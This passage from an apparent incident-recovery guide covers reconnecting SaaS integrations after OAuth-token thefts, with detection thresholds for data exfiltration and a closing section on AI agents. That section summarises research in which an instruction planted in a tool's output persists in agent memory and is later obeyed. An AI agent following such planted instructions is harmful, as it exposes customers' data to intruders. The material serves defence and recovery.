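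The other solution, for customers whose Salesforce team still had to review the package, was the "Approve Uninstalled Connected Apps" permission. It lets the user approve any uninstalled app, including an attacker's. Krempges wrote that this step "simply confirms" that Gainsight's connector is approved and secure, which is misleading because granting the permission does not verify anything about Gainsight.

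The danger depends on who holds the permission. An integration user with no mailbox or telephone is hard to trick, but an employee who authorised the old connection with a personal account has both. *Troubleshoot*, by the sales tool maker Surfe, suggests giving individual users the permission if the administrator doesn't want to install the app for everyone. This gives it to people who, according to Salesforce, don't need it.

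Salesforce describes the permission as allowing users to keep using uninstalled apps as well as approve them, so revoking it may break the connection. The administrator should install the reviewed package and check that the connection still works before removing the permission.

### Other genuine messages that resemble false ones

In September 2025, shortly before Drift returned, Salesloft warned customers that they might receive automated notifications from Drift over the weekend and asked them to disregard them. Clari/Salesloft said this was because engineers were turning on systems for security testing. The warning prevented confusion, but it also told customers to ignore messages from a product that an intruder had recently controlled. If the intruder had returned that weekend and set off a real alert, customers would already have been told to ignore it. Salesloft could have avoided the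 problem by stopping the test systems from sending messages to customers.

A much better rule in the same notice was that Drift would remain inaccessible to customers and outside integrations until Salesloft published a definitive update. Any request to reconnect Drift before then was false or premature, and customers could check for the update on Salesloft's website without judging the message itself. Klue's customers have less to check against, because Salesforce never added a readmission update to its Klue advisory.

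Some of Gainsight's messages resembled those that phishing training teaches people to distrust. On 24 February 2026, *Action Required* (manu_mittal, 2026) gave customers three days to install a new package or risk an interruption. The request was genuine, but it combined a security reason, a short deadline and something to install, much as a forged one would. Gainsight had already told affected customers about the change in January, so this was probably a final reminder. A longer deadline would still have given a cautious administrator time to check the request.

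Salesloft told customers that its staff would contact them to reconcile their data, which gave customers reason to trust an unexpected call. Gainsight's customers had to open a support ticket before anyone would help them move from Google login to SAML. Gainsight's approach is slower but safer, because a call that doesn't relate to an open ticket is easier to recognise as suspicious.

### Comparing the defences

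| Defence | What it stops | What can still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from the customer's own console | Links to false login or consent pages | A caller who guides the user through the genuine console |
| Publishing the application's exact identity | Imitations with a similar name | Device-code requests that use a genuine application |
| Letting only administrators approve apps | Requests sent to other employees | A request that convinces an administrator |
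| Briefings that require a login | Forgeries that customers ask about in time | Forgeries that nobody mentions |
| Stating what the vendor will never request | Requests that break the rule | Requests that follow it |

Starting from the console means ignoring the link in a message, opening the product as usual and checking whether it asks for anything. Schilli gave CoinTracking's users this advice, and it works even against an email that passes every technical check. Because the victims of the telephone campaign were on Salesforce's real website, employees should also never enter a code that someone else has given them.

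An attacker can choose any name for an application, so a vendor that publishes its application's identity should also give the publisher, the package's identification number and the list of permissions, which are harder to imitate together. A device-code attack can still deceive customers when all these details match. In the November operation, victims approved Microsoft's genuine Authentication Broker, and the attacker received the token.

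Restricting approval to administrators reduces the number of people an attacker could trick into approving an app. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who receives a forged request has a 1% chance of approving it, independently of the others. If 400 salespeople can approve apps, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. With three administrators, it is about 3%. One administrator's mistake may expose far more data than a salesperson's, but the difference in probability is large enough to justify the restriction. The Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends this restriction, along with a list of approved apps.

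Gainsight required people to log in to Zoom before joining its briefings. The login proved little, because anyone could create a free account and Gainsight had posted the passcodes on its public forum. Customers also needed to know that the hosts were genuine, which the login did not verify. The briefings were still useful because customers could ask about suspicious messages during them. Gainsight also announced them on its own website, where an impostor could not easily add a fake one. A vendor could improve on this by holding the session inside its product, behind the customer's normal login.

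Cryptio makes accounting software for businesses that hold cryptocurrency. After an intruder entered its platform, it told customers in November 2026 to revoke their API keys at the exchanges that had issued them and not to supply new ones until it confirmed that doing so was safe. It also promised not to request wallet information or API keys, according to Coin Insider's *Cryptio Urges Customers to Revoke Exchange API Keys After Security Breach*. With the platform offline, customers could treat any such request as false.

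The promise will be harder to keep once Cryptio reconnects, because its software needs new keys to read customers' accounts. A vendor can avoid this problem by restricting how it asks for information instead of what it asks for. For example, it can promise never to ask for a key by email or telephone, and tell customers to enter keys only after logging in to the product themselves. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, has a similar rule that it never starts a security change through an unsolicited call.

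Rules about the sender's address are less reliable. After an incident, the cryptocurrency tax software company Awaken told customers that its official emails come only from addresses ending in its domain. A customer who relied on such a rule would have trusted the forged CoinTracking email. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends verifying identity-related requests through a separate channel, such as a known telephone number, which would have exposed the forgery.

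No company appears to have published figures on how many false approvals any of these defences prevents. Customers therefore have to choose based on how the attacks work and how much effort each defence takes. Administrator-only approval and starting reconnection from the console take little effort and don't depend on the vendor writing good messages, so customers should adopt both before the first reconnection request arrives.

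An employee who has approved a false request should report it immediately, because changing the password may not remove the attacker. In the November operation, the attacker kept access after a password reset and lost it only when an administrator deleted the registered device. If the employee approved a false Salesforce app, the administrator should block the app and then check the logs for what it copied.

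## Restarting data flows and monitoring the restored connection

After a customer reauthorises an integration, the vendor can read and write its records again, but the records in the two systems may no longer match. While Salesforce blocked Salesloft's main product for ten days in 2025, each system kept running on its own, according to Clari/Salesloft. Salespeople worked in Salesloft from the last data it had received, while their colleagues kept changing records in Salesforce. Jobs that needed both systems failed or waited. If a vendor simply switches everything back on, old values may overwrite new ones, and automated emails may go to people who cancelled weeks ago.

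### Reconciling the records

Salesloft kept each customer's synchronisation off until its staff had helped that customer reconcile the data, which means comparing the two systems and deciding what each record should contain. It also offered a webinar on the process, *Restoring Your Salesforce Sync*.

Duplicate records are the easiest problem to predict. During the block, customers could add contacts to Salesloft by hand or from a spreadsheet, but Salesloft could not create matching records in Salesforce or link to existing ones. If a colleague had added the same person to Salesforce, the first synchronisation had to match the two records or create a second copy.

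Conflicting changes are harder to reconcile. Suppose a salesperson corrects a contact's phone number in Salesloft on day 3, and a colleague updates the same contact's job title in Salesforce on day 6. A rule that keeps the newest record would restore the old phone number, because the Salesforce record changed last. The vendor needs to compare when each field last changed, or ask the customer which system to trust for which fields.

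A vendor also can't catch up by replaying the changes it missed. Salesforce publishes change events that a program can collect after a short disconnection, but guarantees to store them for only 72 hours, according to its *Event Message Durability*. After a 20-day outage like Gainsight's, the events from the first 17 days may be gone. The vendor then has to query Salesforce for every record that has changed, and an ordinary query does not return deleted records.

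Current values are easier to recover than a history of events. When customers reconnected Gainsight's forum product, Customer Communities, member records refreshed automatically, but posts, comments and votes from the outage did not appear in Salesforce and needed a separate backfill (Brown, 2025, *Communities Salesforce Integration Restoration Guide*). Gainsight promised on 21 November that it could replay those events, but it was still finalising the plan on 9 December, according to IsDown's copy of the product's status page, *Salesforce Connection Failure* (2025).

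Customers of Northpass, Gainsight's training product, did the backfill themselves from an exported file. The file contained every enrolment in the customer's history, so Brown told them to delete everything dated before 20 November and import the rest. Skipping that step would have created duplicates in Salesforce.

Even a correct backfill can trigger unwanted actions. Reynolds (2016), in *Changes to Marketo Salesforce Sync*, warned Marketo users that Salesforce treats a backfilled value as an ordinary change, which can start workflows and third-party apps. If a vendor enters 1,000 late status changes, Salesforce may send 1,000 outdated notifications. Customers should pause any automation that contacts people until the backfill is complete. They should also check which imports start automatically. An older product note, Salesloft's *Introducing Auto-Retry of Salesforce Activities*, describes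 a feature that automatically sends past activities to Salesforce as soon as someone links the two records.

### Stale data and halted jobs

Gainsight's Journey Orchestrator runs automated programmes, such as a series of emails to new customers, and many of them take their participants from Salesforce. On 9 December 2025, the day before Salesforce readmitted it, Gainsight turned off participant syncing in all those programmes. Krempges explained that the programmes might otherwise take in outdated or cached Salesforce data when the connection returned. Gainsight added a switch so that each customer's administrator could turn syncing back on after reviewing the programme.

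Leaving the switch off by default was the right choice. If an administrator forgets to turn it on, the programme gets no new participants, which is much easier to correct than a welcome email sent to a company that has just cancelled.

Other jobs had stopped because of repeated errors. Gainsight planned to restart them itself and give administrators checklists for any that did not resume. It had listed rules, reports and the renewal tool among the functions that depended on Salesforce, so a customer could have data imports, calculations and reports all waiting at once. The customer should run them in that order, because a report that runs before the missing data arrives will finish without an error and still be wrong. The customer should also decide whether each missed job needs to run at all, since some, such as old daily summaries, are no longer needed.

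Gainsight's connection to Gong, which records and analyses sales calls, returned on 19 December. The backlog and new traffic together caused synchronisations to fail. Later that day Gainsight reduced them to two a day, at midnight and noon UTC.

Slowing the traffic was sensible, but it may have left a gap in the data. In a question in November, customers described the Gong integration as looking back only four hours. If that was still true, runs twelve hours apart would each have missed eight hours of calls. Gainsight may have lengthened the lookback period, but Krempges does not mention this in his update. He also doesn't announce a return to the normal schedule in his later updates.

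### The fault of 18 December

On 18 December 2025, some Gainsight customers found that the Salesforce connector had lost access to certain objects (Salesforce's term for types of record, such as contacts) or to fields within them. Rules and data jobs failed. According to Krempges, reauthorising the connector had left an incorrect web address in the configuration of a small number of customers' environments. Customers reported the problem, and Gainsight fixed it the same day.

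Krempges said the error was not a Salesforce permissions problem, although it looked like one. An administrator might reasonably have given the integration user wider permissions to get the jobs running, which would have left the account with access it didn't need after the real fault was gone. Before changing permissions during a recovery, administrators should check whether other customers have the same error.

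### Testing the connection in stages

The G7 Cyber Expert Group recommends that a compromised financial firm first exchange test transactions with a few selected partners. The firm should use low values and current dates, and start in a test system before trying the live one outside business hours. Both sides should agree beforehand on what counts as success and approve a rollback plan. The table adapts these steps to an integration that changes customer records.

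| Stage | What the integration may do | When to continue | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test environment | Read and write invented records | Values match in both directions | Correct the settings and repeat |
| Live system, out of hours | Read real records; write only to test records | Each change appears once and nothing else changes | Stop writing and delete the test records |
| One team | Read and write that team's records, with automated messages off | Record counts agree and a sample matches field by field | Stop writing and restore the old values |
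| Everyone | Work normally, at a limited speed | Every regular job has succeeded once | Return to one team |

Gainsight's guides cover parts of this. In Brown's Northpass guide, customers enrol a test learner in a course, wait up to 30 minutes, and look for the new record in Salesforce. The test is easy, but it checks only one type of record moving in one direction. In Brown's PX guide, customers start a synchronisation manually and then check the data in both systems. Brown warns that data may look stale for two or three cycles, which could mean three days because PX collects Salesforce data once a day.

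PX can't connect to a Salesforce sandbox, a copy of a company's environment used for testing, so its customers have to skip the first stage. They can compensate by giving the integration user read-only access at first and adding write access later, one object at a time. PX is also supposed to write only to fields whose names begin with "PX_", which would prevent a faulty job from overwriting the customer's own fields. However, one customer reported in January 2026 that fields without that exact prefix were still receiving data, so it is safer to test such a limit than to rely on the documentation.

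Disconnecting an integration doesn't undo the changes it has already made. To be able to restore the old values, the customer should export the fields the integration can change before the first live test. The customer should also record the settings, because reconnecting Customer Communities erased them on Gainsight's side. Brown told administrators to take screenshots first. One administrator would not begin until Gainsight confirmed that reconnecting would not delete four years of community history from Salesforce. Brown confirmed this two days later.

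The G7 group advises firms to identify and set aside transactions that are pending or dated in the future. For a sales tool, these would include emails scheduled before the outage, which someone should review before they go out.

### What to watch

Most warning signs of a new theft also have innocent causes, which are especially common in the first weeks after a reconnection. The table's details of the Klue thefts come mainly from Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) and McCabe and Feminella's *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft* (2026).

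| Signal | In the Klue thefts | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | Requests from a handful of outside addresses | The vendor has moved to new servers |
| Client software | Python scripts; in some requests, only the number 5238 | The vendor has updated its program |
| Query volume | Nearly 1,000 queries in 15 minutes | A catch-up synchronisation |
| Objects read | Support cases, contacts, contracts and others | The customer has turned on a feature |
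| Listing of all objects | The first step of the theft | Normal setup; Gainsight's connector also does this |
| Failed requests | Queries that were too large or lacked permission | A fault like the one on 18 December |
| New scopes | None reported | An upgrade that the customer approved |

The source address is the most useful signal if the customer has a complete list of the vendor's addresses. In November 2025, customers had to request Gainsight's list through a support ticket, according to its status page. A list of known bad addresses is less reliable. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) originally included two addresses that belonged to a researcher, and Microsoft had to remove them.

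Salesforce records requests in several logs, and customers also need to use the right one. Datadog Security Labs notes that ApiTotalUsage gives the source address but not the client software. RestApi and ApiEvent give both. Microsoft's security product can alert customers when a connected app uses a new address, reads a new type of record or calls a new part of Salesforce's interface. It also shows which scopes each app holds. Customers need Salesforce's Event Monitoring for near-real-time alerts.

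Alerts for "new" behaviour depend on a comparison with past activity. If that history includes the days of the theft, queries like the thief's may not trigger an alert. If the vendor has rebuilt its servers, almost all activity may look new. The customer should exclude the intrusion period from the comparison and expect many alerts in the first few days.

### An alert based on the Klue thefts

McCabe and Feminella, of the security company ReliaQuest, report that the intruder first listed the available objects and then copied records slowly for almost 24 hours. In at least one customer's environment, the intruder then sent nearly 1,000 queries in 15 minutes, slightly more than one per second. A Salesforce query returns up to 2,000 records at a time, according to Salesforce's *Query Options Header*, so such a burst could return almost 2 million records.

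NopalCyber, a security company, suggests searching the logs for bursts of nearly 1,000 queries in any 15-minute period. This is useful for finding this particular theft afterwards, but a live alarm with the same threshold would go off only when the burst was almost over.

A lower limit catches the burst sooner but also flags legitimate work. Suppose a different 50,000 of a customer's records change every day, and the integration normally collects them each night in 25 queries. The customer sets an alarm at 250 queries in 15 minutes, ten times the usual number. After a 20-day outage, the integration has to collect a million records. Salesforce lets a program request batches as small as 200 records, so the number of queries depends on the batch size the vendor's software requests. The figures below assume that the vendor sends at most one query per second, and fewer if it deliberately slows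 down.

| Activity | Total queries | Most in 15 minutes | Result at a limit of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal nightly sync | 25 | 25 | No alarm |
| Catch-up, 2,000 records per query | 500 | 500 | False alarm |
| Catch-up, 200 records per query | 5,000 | 900 | False alarm |
| Catch-up, 2,000 per query, spread over five hours | 500 | 25 | No alarm |
| The burst in the Klue theft | Nearly 1,000 | Nearly 1,000 | Correct alarm |
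| 2 million records copied evenly over 24 hours | 1,000 | About 10 | Missed theft |

The catch-up with small batches looks almost the same as the Klue burst. The slow theft is quieter than an ordinary night's work, so no limit on 15-minute bursts would find it without also stopping the nightly sync. A useful rule therefore has to consider more than speed:

1. **Address or object.** If a successful request comes from outside the vendor's list of addresses, or reads an object the integration doesn't need, block the app and revoke its tokens.
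2. **Speed.** Outside an agreed catch-up period, stop the connection at 250 queries in 15 minutes.
3. **Daily total.** Outside that period, alert the person on duty when the integration has read 150,000 records in 24 hours, three times the normal amount.
4. **Catch-up allowance.** During the agreed period, ignore the second and third limits, but stop the connection if it reads more than 1.2 million records.
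5. **Software, errors or scopes.** If the client software changes, failed requests rise sharply or a new scope appears, ask the vendor for an explanation before the next scheduled run.

Outside the catch-up period, the second limit would stop the Klue burst in under four minutes if the logs arrive immediately, but the thief could have up to 500,000 records by then. The third limit would detect the slow theft in under two hours. During the catch-up, a thief working from the vendor's own servers could take 200,000 records without exceeding the allowance, so it is worth keeping the period short. It is better still for the vendor to spread the work over several hours, because the customer can then leave the speed limit on.

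These limits suit only the invented customer. A real customer should calculate its own limits using a few weeks of logs from before the theft. It should also count the records that changed during the outage before allowing the catch-up.

### Who can stop the connection again

The vendor, the customer and the platform can each stop the connection, but they stop different things. A vendor can pause its own jobs within minutes and resume them without asking anyone for consent. This is the best response to bad data, such as duplicates or overwritten fields. Pausing jobs doesn't stop a thief who has copied a token, because the thief's requests don't depend on those jobs.

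If the customer suspects theft, it should act in Salesforce. McCabe and Feminella recommend ending the integration user's sessions and revoking its tokens, or disabling the user altogether. Security software can do this automatically in seconds. But if a false alarm revokes the tokens, somebody has to authorise the integration again, so the rule above reserves automatic revocation for the signals with the fewest innocent causes. When a query limit is exceeded, the software could instead disable the integration user while someone checks, though this would also cut off any other product that uses the same account.

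A customer should know both methods, in case the page for managing connected apps fails again as it did in August 2026. The platform operator can also cut off every customer's connection at once, as Salesforce did in the original incidents, but it may not notice a problem that affects only one customer.

The G7 group also lists gentler measures, including pausing traffic in only one direction. A customer whose integration is writing wrong values could remove its write permission but let it keep reading, so that dashboards stay current while the vendor finds the fault. Whoever is on duty should be able to take any of these steps without approval, but restarting the connection can wait for approval from the managers who own the data.

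### When closer monitoring can end

The G7 group recommends closer monitoring "for an agreed period" but doesn't suggest a length. The vendors' choices give little guidance. Salesloft listed its Salesforce connection as "monitoring" for 52 days and closed the incident with a single sentence that gave no reason. Gainsight monitored Customer Communities for 95 days, until 18 March 2026, and its closing notice, as shown on IsDown, was equally brief.

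A fixed number of days is a poor criterion for ending monitoring because some faults, such as those caused by Gainsight's 30-day limit, take longer to appear. A job that runs once a quarter may not fail until the third month.

The monitoring period should end when every regular job has succeeded at least once, the record counts in the two systems agree, and somebody has explained each alert. The vendor should also have removed temporary measures such as the reduced Gong schedule, because the connection has not been tested under normal traffic while they remain. This would probably take one to three months for most customers.

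After that, the customer can stop its daily checks and raise the query limits. It should keep the alerts for unknown addresses and unexpected objects permanently, since they take little effort to maintain and remain useful long after the attack on the vendor. Microsoft's product can also identify apps that nobody has used for 90 days or more, so the customer can revoke an abandoned connection before another attacker finds its token.

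## Further checks when the integration is an AI agent

An ordinary connector follows fixed rules, so it should behave as it did before the theft once its code, credentials and data are clean. An AI agent uses a language model to choose its next action, partly based on text it has saved or looked up. If an intruder has changed that text, the agent may follow the intruder's instructions even when its tokens are clean. Nobody appears to have reported this in the Drift, Gainsight or Klue cases, but laboratory experiments show it can happen.

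### What an agent keeps

| What the agent keeps | What could go wrong after new tokens arrive | What to check before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory, the notes it saved in earlier sessions | A planted instruction comes back in a later task | Every entry added or edited since the intruder first entered |
| Stored instructions from the vendor or customer | An altered instruction applies to every task | Differences from the last approved copy |
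| Tool descriptions, which tell the model what each tool does | An altered description leads the agent to misuse a tool | Differences from the tool publisher's version |
| Retrieved documents | A document with hidden instructions stays in the search index | The source of each document; rebuild the index if in doubt |
| Pending tasks | A task from before the revocation runs after it | Whether its owner still wants it |
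| Authority passed to other agents | Another agent still has a working token | Every token issued further down the chain |

Blocking an integration's access to a platform may not stop its AI agents. While Salesforce blocked Salesloft's main product in 2025, Clari/Salesloft told customers that its AI agents were "not impacted". The agents that researched accounts and personalised emails kept working from customer data synced before the block, web data and Salesloft's own activity records. By the tenth day of the block, an agent could have drafted an email about a deal using data that didn't show a colleague had closed it in Salesforce a week earlier.

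Mandiant found no compromise of Salesloft's production systems, so outdated drafts were probably the worst risk in that incident. If an intruder has had access to the product itself, the vendor should pause the agents as well as the connection.

### How long planted text lasts

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) measured what happens after an agent reads one planted instruction. The agent worked through a series of ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, each in a new session. The researchers added the instruction once, to a tool's output during the first task, so after that it could influence the agent only through memory. They tested five memory systems, and the table shows results from 93 runs of 3 to 35 tasks each.

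| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the instruction | Later tasks in which the instruction came back | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed | Runs in which the agent obeyed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |

When the researchers had another model refine the instruction for each memory system, the agent obeyed in 9% to 46% of later tasks.

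The agent also copied the instruction into new notes about work the instruction had influenced. Copies appeared in 18% to 40% of the tasks in which any planted text came back. A vendor therefore has to delete the original entry and also check entries the agent wrote after the intruder left.

In longer runs of up to 60 tasks, the effect faded with four of the systems. With Letta, the agent still obeyed the instruction about 15% of the time more than 30 tasks after reading it. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, the agent obeyed in at most 5% of later tasks, and in none with Letta. An agent that a customer has used for years is probably closer to this last test, because its memory would hold many genuine notes alongside a planted one.

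### Removing it without losing the rest

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted content could be removed from an agent's memory. The researchers ran 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. On average, the planted content entered memory in 84.2% of cases and went on to cause the intended harm in 50.3%. The researchers then asked the agent to clean up its memory without telling it what to look for.

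The agent properly repaired about 56 of every 100 poisoned memories. In another 30, it removed the planted content but also lost something the customer needed, and in the remaining 14 the planted content survived. An engineer should do better if they know what the intruder planted, but they can't search for instructions they don't know about.

The results depended heavily on the combination of memory system, model and agent program. With the A-MEM memory system and the GPT-5.5 model, proper repair succeeded in 93% of cases under the agent program OpenClaw but only 24% under Hermes. Chen and colleagues ran each case only once per combination, so small differences mean little, but this gap is 69 percentage points. A vendor therefore can't rely on a memory system's good results in another product.

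Some memory systems mark an outdated entry as invalid instead of deleting it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five systems with an old company policy marked as revoked, together with its replacement. Graphiti returned both policies to the agent by default, and Mem0 did so with one setting changed. With these two systems, agents running on nine models followed the revoked policy in 43.1% of 1,620 trials.

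Telling the agent to disregard outdated facts reduced this only to 37.2%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was outdated. Filtering out revoked entries before the agent read them reduced it to zero. The policies were the company's own, so the experiment didn't test resistance to an attacker. The same filter should work on a planted entry, but only if someone has found and marked it. When each system received the policies as plain text and had to notice the change itself, three of the five marked nothing in any of nine scenarios.

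Given these results, a vendor whose agent was exposed should restore the agent's memory from a copy made before the intruder first entered, or clear it. Inspecting entries one by one makes sense only if a reset would lose something valuable to the customer. Other stored material may need a different repair. *PropGuard* (2026), a proposed defence for groups of agents, removes planted passages from a poisoned memory but discards a corrupted tool result entirely. In both cases, it has the agent redo the task.

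### Which grants fall with the first one

Suppose a sales manager authorises a planning agent to read her contacts and send email on her behalf. The planning agent passes the email work to a sub-agent. It presents its own credential and the manager's token through OAuth token exchange, and receives a new token for the job. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the new token can name the manager and the agent separately, so a service can see who is acting for whom.

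Now suppose the platform revokes the manager's grant.

| What the agents hold | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Planning agent's refresh token | It stops working |
| Planning agent's access token | It stops at once or when it expires, depending on the platform |
| Sub-agent's exchanged token | It stops if the platform linked it to the manager's grant; otherwise it may work until it expires |
| Sub-agent's API key for another service | It works until someone cancels it there |
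| Sub-agent's grant from a different manager | It continues, as it should |
| An email the sub-agent has already scheduled | It goes out unless someone cancels it |

Revoking a token may not revoke a new token that was issued in exchange for it. *ResidualAuth* (2026) notes that the OAuth standard for token exchange doesn't require a lasting link between the two, so whether a revocation spreads depends on the platform. Vault, a product that stores and issues secrets, normally revokes a token's "children" along with it, but it can issue "orphan" tokens, which have no parent and so aren't revoked this way.

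Revoking everything further down the chain is simple. At least one working product, described in *xChk* (2026), revokes the agents below a parent agent, along with their API keys, when the parent is deleted. However, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) warns that this can cut off agents that other people share, and can still miss a message or reservation that an agent has already handed on. In the example, the second manager would lose her email agent, but the first manager's scheduled email would still go out.

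To revoke and reissue only what is necessary, the vendor needs a record of each transfer of authority, including:

- the user who gave the original permission
- the agent that passed it on and the agent that received it
- the scopes at each step
- the tokens and keys involved, with their expiry dates
- any unfinished tasks.

With this record, the vendor could let the sub-agent send the manager's email without restoring its access to her contacts. But somebody has to reduce the scopes deliberately. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that a token can list every agent that has acted without the grant's scopes automatically narrowing from one agent to the next.

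Vendors will mostly have to build these records themselves. *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every service check a chain of several agents back to the original person. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests two partial remedies. Services can share revocation notices through the Shared Signals Framework protocol, and a credential can be limited to a fixed number of uses, which reduces the damage if it is revoked late.

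### How Asana reconnected its agents' access

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The service runs an MCP server, and the AI application connects to it as a client. Asana, which makes project management software, launched its MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it found a bug that could have exposed one organisation's information to MCP users at another. UpGuard (2025) reports that Asana took the server offline, fixed the code and found no sign that anyone had exploited the bug.

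Asana notified customers on 16 June, and the server was working again the next day, according to IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). Lyons reported for The Register that Asana had reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand. Asana told customers it wanted them to know about the problem and control when they reconnected, which was a good reason to require manual reconnection even though no thief was involved.

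Fixing the server couldn't remove information that customers' AI applications had already collected. Asana asked customers to delete any data that wasn't theirs. BeyondMachines' *Asana reports logic flaw in AI integration feature exposing customer data* also recommends that administrators audit AI-generated summaries. They should check long-term memory too, since an agent might have saved another company's project details there and could repeat them once reconnected.

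### One administrator instead of many consents

Companies can now avoid much of this manual work by using MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, which the project declared stable in June 2026. The extension replaces separate consent prompts for each server with one company login, according to InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026).

1. An administrator decides which employees may use which AI applications with which MCP servers.
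2. An employee logs in through the company's identity provider, such as Okta.
3. The identity provider signs a short-lived statement that this user, through this application, may reach this server.
4. The application exchanges the statement for an access token.

The last two steps come from Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* and from *Identity Assertion Authorization Grant*, a proposed internet standard by Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2025). After a mass revocation, a company with 401 connections could restore them by changing one policy if the application, the server and the identity provider all support the extension. Asana was among the first seven services to support it, according to the developer article *EMA readiness*.

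The same convenience makes a mistake more serious. An administrator could connect the wrong application for the whole company, as could an intruder who takes over the administrator's account, and no employee would see a consent screen that might raise doubts. The identity provider also may not be able to immediately stop an agent that already holds an access token.

Posta, Pathan and Kobler argue in *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth* that asking each user to consent is "the wrong model" for companies. They work for Okta and solo.io, which have products to promote, but their argument is sound for a company restoring hundreds of connections, because many employees would approve the requests without reading them. Having administrators grant access centrally is safer if two of them must approve each restored application. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that access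 can follow existing roles and groups, so a company could also restore one team before the others.

### Context.ai withdrew its agent

A breach at Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, shows what can happen without central control. In June 2025, Context.ai launched an AI office suite for consumers, with agents that could act in users' other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's settings appear to have allowed that grant to apply to the company's Google Workspace.

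In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment, hired CrowdStrike, closed the environment and shut down the consumer product. In April it learned from Vercel and its own further investigation that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's Google account, moved from there into Vercel's systems and read settings where customers had stored keys and passwords.

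Context.ai therefore withdrew the application instead of reinstating it. The company still sells an enterprise product, which it describes as a separate platform. According to a security researcher cited in Borecraft (2026), Google deleted the account behind the application, but Context.ai's statement doesn't mention this.

Withdrawing an agent avoids the question of whether it is safe to reconnect, but doesn't finish the recovery. Google had issued the tokens, so closing Context.ai's servers couldn't cancel them. Context.ai doesn't report revoking any tokens in March, and neither it nor Vercel has published the date of the first access to Vercel, so it is unclear whether revoking them promptly would have prevented the breach. A vendor that retires an agent should still revoke its tokens, delete its registration with each platform and tell customers to check for it. Vercel published the application's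 identifier so that other companies could check for it, and closed its own incident on 16 October 2026.

### Bringing an agent back in stages

Nobody appears to have tested a complete restart procedure for a compromised agent. The order below combines established security practice with inference from the memory experiments.

| Stage | What the agent may do | When to continue | Established practice | Inference |
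|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inspect or reset | Nothing | Memory, instructions and tool descriptions come from a trusted copy; staff have dealt with old tasks and tokens | Rebuilding compromised systems from a trusted source | Treating memory like an infected server |
| 2. Read-only access | Read records and prepare drafts | Regular tasks work and no draft contains an unexplained recipient or instruction | Granting the fewest permissions needed | Using drafts to look for planted instructions |
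| 3. Human approval | Propose changes, which a person accepts or rejects | Staff have reviewed every regular type of change without finding a serious error | Human oversight while a service returns | Deciding how many proposals are enough |
| 4. Full scope | Make routine changes alone | – | Expanding access gradually | Keeping approval for deletions, bulk exports and new recipients |

The first stage matters most because a trial with no visible problems is weak evidence that an agent's memory is clean. In the runs by Yang and colleagues, Letta stored the planted instruction 99% of the time, but the agent obeyed it at least once in only 17% of runs. A customer watching a similar series of tasks would therefore usually have seen nothing wrong. The agent should not save new memories during the second stage, because it could copy a planted instruction that the inspection missed.

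Read-only access has to cover everything the agent can use, so an agent that can't change Salesforce but can still send email isn't read-only. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of a token that permits both reading documents and sending email, with nothing to stop the agent from combining them to send confidential data outside the company.

Some services also make this stage harder to set up. Asana tells developers to leave scopes out of an MCP authorisation request, and including them produces an error, so a customer can't use the request to ask for read-only access. The customer would have to limit the Asana account that the agent uses, or use the AI application to turn off the tools that make changes.

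Human approval works only if reviewers have time to read what they approve. If an agent proposes 300 changes a day and each takes 20 seconds to check, the review takes 100 minutes. A reviewer with only half an hour will start approving changes without reading them, so the customer should limit the agent to about 90 proposals a day at first. The reviewer should see the record, its old and new values, and the recipient of any message, since the agent's summary could leave out something important.

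Sub-agents should return only after the main agent has passed the third stage, each with a new token for its own task. By then the vendor knows which permissions the agents used and can leave the others out of the final grant.
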